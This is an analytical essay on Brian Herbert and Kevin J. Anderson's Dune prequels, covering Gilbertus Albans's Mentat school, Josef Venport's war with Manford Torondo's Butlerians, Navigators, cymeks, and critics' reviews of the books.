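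The Butlerians assume that anyone who raises an idea believes it. They are right to suspect Albans, who loves a robot as a father, but Mentats have to consider ideas they may not hold to do their work. Nobody can estimate the danger from thinking machines if only one answer is safe to give. Once the students know this, the school can still train good calculators, but its forecasts are worthless on the most important question of the age.

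Albans's silence also helps Torondo's side more than the other. Torondo often uses Mentat calculations and strategies, and Albans located the 25 derelict warships for him. Those ships were harmless, but a Mentat who never comments on how his work is used would presumably find an inhabited target just as readily.

The rule even spoils Albans's advice. When Roderick tells him that the school is too close to the Butlerian headquarters, Albans replies that Torondo lives on the other side of the continent and has no quarrel with the school, and asks why the school should worry. But Albans worries more about the Butlerians than the swamp's predators, and he knows there are enough of them to cause havoc. A Mentat's only job is to give honest projections, and he has withheld one from the Emperor's closest adviser, who might have been able to act on it.

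### The oath, the siege and the execution

This account of the school's end relies on plot summaries and a review rather than the published chapter. Torondo grows bolder, and Albans refuses to force his Mentats to swear an oath to the Butlerians. The Butlerians invade the school, and Albans's past as a "machine sympathizer" comes out. Villordsutch (2014), in *Book Review*, describes him defending his students against thousands of zealots at the risk of his own life. Torondo executes him, while Anna escapes with Erasmus.

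Albans refuses to swear a false oath even though he already lies about his age and history, perhaps because he would have to impose this lie on his students. His refusal also follows from his own rule against advocacy, because people who swear loyalty to a movement become its advocates. For years, following the rule mostly meant keeping quiet, which was also safe. The oath is probably the first time that following it is more dangerous than breaking it.

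Albans's compromises with the Butlerians kept him alive and gave him time to train many more Mentats, whom noble houses across the Imperium came to rely on. He died after refusing another compromise. Kirkus Reviews still has a point when it says that he has "perhaps fatally" compromised, because Torondo learned from each concession that pressure worked, and Albans got less practice at resisting it.

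Neutrality is safest when both sides want it or someone stronger enforces it. VenHold already refuses to serve Lampadas, and Emperor Salvador is too weak to control Torondo. The Emperor's sister lives at Albans's school, but even her presence doesn't prevent the attack. A zealous movement also has a reason to object to neutral experts in particular. People respect experts for their usefulness, so their refusal to join suggests to everyone else that refusing is reasonable.

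The plot is a poor test of this because Albans really was hiding a robot. An innocent headmaster might have overcome the accusations, or at least died without seeming to prove Torondo right. But in the summaries, the refused oath comes before the invasion and the exposure, so the school would probably have been attacked even if he had been innocent.

Frank Herbert's Mentats also failed to stay out of politics. In his version of their history, according to Dune Wiki's *Order of Mentats*, Albans took refuge with the Bene Tleilax, who hoped to absorb his order. Leto II later suppressed the Mentats as a centre of independent opposition.

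### What reviewers made of the school

Roland Green, writing in Booklist, placed Albans and his school at the centre of the novel and praised the series' "intelligent exploration" of the period. He also said that Valya Harkonnen wanted revenge on Albans, though her target is Vorian Atreides. Villordsutch had found many of the earlier prequels clunky but enjoyed this one, and thought that Albans compromised his principles for Torondo out of love for his school and pupils. That reading is generous, since Albans also has his own life to protect, but the refused oath supports it.

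The blog At Boundary's Edge gave the novel five out of five in 2021 and had the most to say about the Mentats. Its reviewer noted the irony of teaching Mentats lessons derived from machines. The reviewer also saw that Albans had nowhere to turn, since the Butlerians would kill him for his secret and Josef Venport would only exploit it. The reviewer thought this helped explain why Mentats in *Dune* work for anyone, on the principle "Better to be used than killed", and added that people who assert the primacy of humankind "end up treated as less than human themselves." Torondo used Albans and then killed him, which makes the principle look doubtful.

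Jackson (2014), in *Mentats of Dune Review*, called the mental training a "new technology" that the fanatics attack. By that definition, Torondo would have been inconsistent to approve of it. But so broad a definition would also cover Anari's swordsmanship, and the dispute over the oath was about loyalty.

Stephen Hubbard, reviewing the novel for Bookreporter, called it "a book of extremes, on both sides", with people in the middle who suffer for it. He enjoyed it but warned that constant jumping between worlds makes the first quarter very slow. Kirkus found the narration flat and the characters not quite believable, and considered the schools of thought inevitably more important than the individuals. That seems less true of Albans than of most of the characters, since his affection for a robot and for his students gets him into trouble that his philosophy was supposed to prevent.

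## Josef Venport's fight with the Butlerians and how it ends (2014–2016)

Josef Venport secretly sent people to train at the Mentat School, according to BreezeWiki's *Josef Venport*, a copy of an article from the fan-written Dune Wiki. One of them, Draigo Roget, became a star student of Albans and then Venport's chief Mentat. When the school fell, Draigo escaped with Anna Corrino and the robot Erasmus, and Anna and Erasmus ended up under Venport's control.

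Venport agrees that humans had to destroy the thinking machines, but he doesn't see why they should give up everything else. He makes this case in *Dune: Red Plague*, a short story that Brian Herbert and Anderson published in November 2016 to accompany *Navigators of Dune*. He wants to use the best surviving technology to start a golden age and thinks Torondo's followers want a dark age.

The best evidence for Venport's side comes from Rohan Zim, a doctor who doesn't work for him. Zim recalls that a Butlerian mob burned down the old Suk medical school on Salusa Secundus. Butlerians also protest against basic advances in surgery, oppose research that would have produced more food, and find advanced prosthetics abhorrent. Torondo rides on Anari Idaho's shoulders instead of using prosthetics, another case of a person taking the place of a machine.

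According to BreezeWiki, Venport ignored the Butlerians until they affected his profits. That motive doesn't refute his case against them, since a vaccine works just as well if the person shipping it is greedy. But he is the kind of advocate Torondo warns about, someone who profits from the exceptions he asks for.

### A company that most planets depend on

VenHold once had the exclusive right to use Holtzman engines, which fold space so ships can cross between stars almost instantly. Emperor Jules Corrino ended that monopoly, and rivals such as Celestial Transport began offering cheaper flights without Navigators. In the Legends of Dune trilogy, about one in ten of the early flights without a Navigator destroys the ship. At that rate, a ship has a 35% chance of surviving ten flights (0.9¹⁰). Ships with older engines are much safer, but their trips take weeks or months.

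Venport cheated even though he had the better product. According to BreezeWiki, Draigo recruited young Freemen, desert people from Arrakis, by telling them about worlds full of water. Venport then used them to sabotage his competitors' ships to make their safety records look even worse. Customers who paid extra for a safe flight were partly paying to avoid VenHold's sabotage.

His businesses also support one another. Spice from Arrakis produces Navigators, who make his ships safe. The ships carry everyone's cargo, and his banks hold deposits from many planets. In Herbert and Anderson's *Navigators of Dune* (2016), his wife, Cioba, says that more than half the planets in the Imperium depend on VenHold for commerce. She asks whether people would rather have a distant emperor or regular shipments of food and spice.

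Venport says he doesn't want to rule. He wants a sensible emperor who asks for his advice, and he calls politics a tool for his business interests. But an emperor who needs Venport's ships to feed his subjects would find that advice hard to refuse. Emperor Roderick Corrino objects more to Venport owning the monopoly than to the monopoly itself. When General Vinson Roon complains that no one man should control so much, Roderick corrects him: "I should hold that much power, and no one else."

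### How spice makes a Navigator

On Kolhar, Venport's headquarters planet, hundreds of sealed tanks fill a valley, each holding a Navigator candidate in concentrated spice gas. The gas deforms the body and expands the mind until the candidate can grasp the calculations for folding space and foresee a safe path through it. In the novels, no unmodified brain can do this. Norma Cenva, Venport's great-grandmother, became the first Navigator more than a century earlier, and she is the only one who can fold space with her mind alone.

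Navigators, like Mentats, let the Imperium manage without computers, but a Mentat is an ordinary person with unusual training. He can change employers or, like Albans, refuse an oath. A Navigator lives in a tank, speaks through a device and needs a steady supply of spice, which in this period mostly comes from Venport. Trying to become a Navigator can also be fatal, as it was for Venport's grandfather Adrien.

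Norma doesn't seem to regret any of this, and her main goal is to create more Navigators. What the other Navigators have gained or lost is harder to judge. At Boundary's Edge (2021) says that readers who have watched Navigators from their origins are still "none the wiser" about what Navigators want. The reviewer, who gave the third novel five out of five, likes the mystery. It is a little alarming for passengers, because they trust their lives to a mind they don't understand, and that was supposed to be a reason to avoid thinking machines.

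### From an embargo to the murder of an emperor

BreezeWiki traces the arming of VenHold to a dispute over an abandoned shipyard. Draigo and Albans calculated where the thinking machines had left it, and Venport seized it from the head of Celestial Transport. He hoped the automated shipyard would produce countless ships, but Torondo's forces destroyed it and killed thousands of VenHold employees. Venport then fitted his whole fleet with the latest weapons and shields.

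By *Mentats of Dune*, Venport is "ruthlessly embargoing" every planet that takes the Butlerian pledge, as Kirkus Reviews puts it. VenHold delivers nothing until the planet renounces Torondo. The embargo might make undecided planets hesitate to sign, and a company can reasonably refuse to serve people who blow up its ships. But on a planet that has already signed, it also punishes everybody who opposed the pledge. It gets the pledge's supporters used to living without Venport, which is roughly what Torondo wants for them.

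Each leader eventually offered a bounty on the other. On Arrakis, Taref, one of the Freemen, shot and killed a body double he mistook for Torondo. To ruin Venport, Torondo went to Emperor Salvador and demanded that he take over all spice mining, and Salvador agreed.

Torondo had meanwhile made an enemy of Roderick, the Emperor's brother. According to plot summaries of *Mentats*, Torondo incited a riot in which Roderick's young daughter died. In the third novel, Torondo's adviser Sister Woodra calls the death an accident and considers the matter settled, but Anari expects Roderick to blame them anyway.

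Venport decided to kill Emperor Salvador and put Roderick on the throne. According to BreezeWiki, he lured Salvador aboard a spice harvester on Arrakis and paid the spotters to delay their warning of an approaching sandworm. Venport escaped in a small flyer, and the worm swallowed the harvester. But one of Salvador's guards had already sent a message to the imperial barge. Taref had orders to sabotage the barge so that it could never return, but out of guilt he did only part of the job. The barge reached the capital while Venport was there congratulating the new Emperor, and Norma had to fold space to rescue him.

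Venport is right about the brothers. Salvador has left the military corrupt and badly led, and Roderick begins to clean it up as soon as he takes the throne. But the murder prevents the alliance Venport wants. Roderick already hates the Butlerians and tells Roon that wiping them out would not be so terrible. He refuses to join Venport only because he would be cooperating with his brother's killer. If Venport had let Salvador live, he could have had an ally in the palace with a strong reason to restrain Torondo.

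Venport can't understand this refusal. He thinks Roderick should fine him a large sum for the murder so that commerce can return to normal. He is annoyed that Roderick won't "see reason", and mistakes Roderick's grief over his brother's death for a failure of logic.

He responds by withdrawing his ships from trade, and many planets soon run short of provisions. He also keeps seventy imperial warships that were aboard a VenHold carrier when the crisis began. The withdrawal can't have been complete for long, since Cioba says that planets still trade with VenHold, and in *Red Plague* VenHold delivers at higher prices to those that can pay.

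### The new cymeks

The original cymeks were tyrants before Omnius took power from them. Venport's scientists at Denali, a secret laboratory on a poisonous planet, have built new ones. Three of them, taller than many buildings, guard the spaceport on Kolhar. Venport blames the earlier horrors on the power-hungry people inside the machines, and he has instead installed the brains of failed Navigators, which are silent, brooding and obedient.

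This argument is fair up to a point. A cymek does only what its brain decides, so a better brain should make a safer cymek. But nobody has much experience of what a failed Navigator might decide later, and Venport breaks his own rule. Early in *Navigators of Dune*, Draigo drops three cymeks near the capital of Lampadas at night to frighten the Butlerians and, if possible, kill Torondo. The third contains Ptolemy, a scientist who gave up his body voluntarily and who hates Torondo for burning a friend alive and forcing him to watch. His anger is justified, but in a giant armed body it makes him little safer than the old cymeks.

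The city's residents come out of their homes to see what has landed. Torondo evidently survives the raid, since he later attacks Kolhar.

The scientists at Denali also draw on Erasmus, who is clearly a thinking machine and tormented humans during the war. Over the trilogy, Venport moves from refitted hulls to an automated shipyard, then to cymeks and help from a robot. By the final battle, according to BreezeWiki, he has also reactivated combat robots. Torondo predicted this kind of slide, and Venport's conduct is the strongest evidence for his prediction.

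Torondo provoked much of this, though. Venport armed his fleet after Torondo ordered the attack on the shipyard, and he sent the new cymeks against Torondo himself. In peacetime he might have been content with refitted cargo ships. Each step may make the next more likely, but much more so during a war.

### The vaccine ship in *Dune: Red Plague*

In *Red Plague*, both men face an epidemic on Walgis, a planet that the thinking machines once ravaged and one of the first to take the Butlerian pledge. The disease is killing thousands of people there, though other planets have nearly eradicated it. The Suk doctors have a vaccine and treatments but need a VenHold ship to deliver them.

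Venport first answers, "Let them cry." He points out that the plague is reducing the number of Butlerians and asks why that isn't a good thing. Zim tells him that Suk doctors swear an oath to treat the sick, and Venport asks for a better argument. Draigo says the doctors are already giving away the medicine, so the trip would cost very little. It might also soften the Emperor, make Venport look generous and even turn Walgis against Torondo. Venport agrees and tells Zim to save the people in his name, "whether or not they deserve it."

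Zim leaves with 100,000 doses, fewer than he needs. He plans to train local people to give the injections and to use antibodies from recovered patients to treat the rest. Venport had selfish reasons for helping, but that would not have changed how many lives were saved, at least at first. It might have later, if helping a planet had stopped being good publicity.

Torondo's warships already surround Walgis to keep the infected from leaving. He has forbidden anyone to land and help, and has spent three days praying for the sick and blessing them from orbit. When Zim announces the vaccines and thanks Venport, Torondo tells the people of Walgis, "You are strong enough without medicine." He reminds them that Rayna Butler recovered from a worse plague because God wanted her to. Then he tells them to rejoice and orders his ships to open fire, and they destroy the medical ship.

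He understands the offer better than Venport would like. Draigo recommended it as a way to do "serious psychological damage" to the Butlerian movement, and Venport made renouncing the pledge a condition of normal trade. If one of the first planets to take the pledge drops its principles as soon as its people fall ill, other planets will notice.

Torondo could have kept the VenHold crew away and let the doctors land. He could even have seized the vaccine and handed it out in his own name, which would have been humane and excellent propaganda, but his objection to medicine rules this out. Rayna's example is also poor evidence for relying on prayer, because others who prayed died and never had the chance to lead a movement.

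Torondo doesn't entirely trust his own argument either. If God will heal the faithful, a vaccine is unnecessary but hardly a threat. Torondo fires because he wants to protect his people from "their own weaknesses", so he expects them to accept the medicine if given the choice. His followers' suffering moves him, and he prays for them, but he lets them die to keep them loyal.

Venport is outraged, though he still doesn't care about the sick. He has lost one small ship and some doctors who weren't his employees. He concludes that Torondo refused the cure because it came from Venport. That conclusion is partly vanity, since Torondo's broadcast rejects medicine in general.

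Draigo admits that he had seen "a very small possibility" of this response and apologizes for not giving it enough weight. He had plenty of warning, since Butlerians had burned a medical school and killed his own teacher, and Torondo had already kept help away from Walgis. Those events are better evidence that his estimate was too low than the surprise itself, because unlikely things sometimes happen.

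Venport would probably have sent the ship even at much worse odds, because he had little to lose. The doctors and the people of Walgis had far more at stake. A higher estimate might have persuaded Draigo to leave Venport's name out of it, or to find out whether Torondo would let the ship through.

Draigo decides that he must learn to "think more irrationally". This seems like the wrong lesson. Torondo's decision follows quite well from his beliefs that souls matter more than bodies and that technology corrupts souls. Draigo went wrong by assuming that Torondo would put his followers' lives first. To predict Torondo, a Mentat needs to reason carefully from premises he finds repulsive, and Albans had stopped his students from openly debating the other side's premises.

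At the end of the story, Venport is confident that primitives are no match for VenHold. Draigo reviews the facts and says quietly, "And yet, I fear they will win."

### How the war ends

This account of the battles follows BreezeWiki's summary. Torondo rejects all sophisticated machines, but he makes an exception for forbidden atomic weapons, which he gets from a sympathetic nobleman and uses to devastate Kolhar. Norma warns Venport in time for him to flee to Arrakis with what remains of his fleet, and he asks Roderick for peace. Roderick agrees on condition that Venport attack Lampadas, but he also sends a hidden fleet with orders to attack both sides once they have weakened each other.

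VenHold has better ships, but the Butlerians are willing to die. They ram Venport's ships and fire lasers at the shields. A laser hitting a shield can vaporize a ship, so Venport has to lower the shields, which exposes his fleet to ordinary fire. Then the imperial fleet appears, and Venport escapes to Denali by threatening to kill Anna.

Roderick follows him there. Venport plans to use Anna as a hostage again, but she kills herself. During the battle, Norma appears on the Emperor's flagship and agrees to take the VenHold ships away in exchange for Roderick's promise to spare all present and future Navigators. Her withdrawal leaves Denali open to attack. Venport feels betrayed, though he has always known she cared most about making Navigators.

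As imperial troops overrun the laboratory, Venport considers suicide. Norma offers him her tank instead, because Roderick's promise will cover him if he begins to turn into a Navigator. Venport accepts, and Roderick eventually does too, so Venport survives by becoming a Navigator.

Torondo and Erasmus both die. Villordsutch's 2017 review complains about their "sudden demises" but doesn't describe them, and BreezeWiki's article on Venport leaves the deaths out. Roderick permits Navigators, and other plot summaries add that the deal dissolves VenHold and establishes the Spacing Guild. None of these accounts mentions a new law on computers or other machines, so Roderick's mercy towards the Navigators doesn't show that he found a compromise between Torondo and Venport on technology.

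Much of the world of *Dune* is now in place. Venport also sheltered Raquella's Sisters after Salvador outlawed their order, so the Bene Gesserit and the Guild both owe him a good deal. Roderick wanted nobody else to hold Venport's power and got rid of him, but the monopoly survives. In *Dune*, the Guild controls space travel and banking, and it props up emperors without openly ruling. Its Navigators still need spice, which lets Paul Atreides control them by threatening the supply. Under that threat, the Guild forces the last emperor of Roderick's Corrino dynasty to give up his throne.

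Villordsutch found Roderick rather pathetic and thought he won only because everyone around him was fighting. That is a little harsh, since Roderick arranged the fight at Lampadas. The reviewer also disliked the cymeks and preferred smaller details, such as how Anari changes as soon as she no longer has to carry Torondo and, above all, Valya Harkonnen's changes to the Sisterhood. At Boundary's Edge praised how the ending turns an age of deadly robots into Frank Herbert's feudal one, and liked how little the feud between the Atreides and the Harkonnens matters to the wider war. Publishers Weekly's *Navigators of Dune* (2016) called the book a "campy finale" with a slow start and no nuanced characters, but expected the ending to satisfy fans. In *Navigators of Dune (Mini-Review)* (2023), a blogger picked Erasmus as a favourite character because he studies human emotions without realizing how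 many he has.

### Whether Venport stands for reason

The publisher's line about reason facing fanaticism closely matches the view of Venport's side in the novel. As Draigo, who works for Venport, prepares to drop the cymeks on Lampadas, he thinks of the war as "the triumph of reason over fanaticism, of civilization over barbarism", and adds that all of Venport's people understand this. Anderson was more careful in his November 2014 post about planning the book, where he set "barbarian fanatics" against Venport's "enlightened but ruthless" forces. Publishers Weekly went further and called Venport "Stalinesque".

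Venport's beliefs about the world are more accurate than Manford Torondo's. He is right that vaccines work and that a refitted cargo ship is not a new Omnius. People would be much safer living under Venport than under Torondo, as long as their planet could pay and had not signed the pledge.

But Venport uses "reason" to mean both getting the facts right and agreeing to his terms. He expects planets under embargo to see reason by renouncing Torondo, and he expects Roderick to see reason by accepting money for his brother. Venport calls himself the one man with the rational thinking to save humanity, and he can use that belief to justify nearly anything, as Torondo can use his vision. At the end of *Red Plague*, Venport says they must crush the Butlerians whatever weapons or sacrifices it takes, and Draigo, his trained adviser, agrees.

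Zim acts more reasonably than either leader. He dislikes the Butlerians and thinks their beliefs are wrong, but he still tries to cure them, with a medicine that works and a plan to stretch the supply. He does misjudge Torondo, whose blockade he has just praised as a sensible quarantine.
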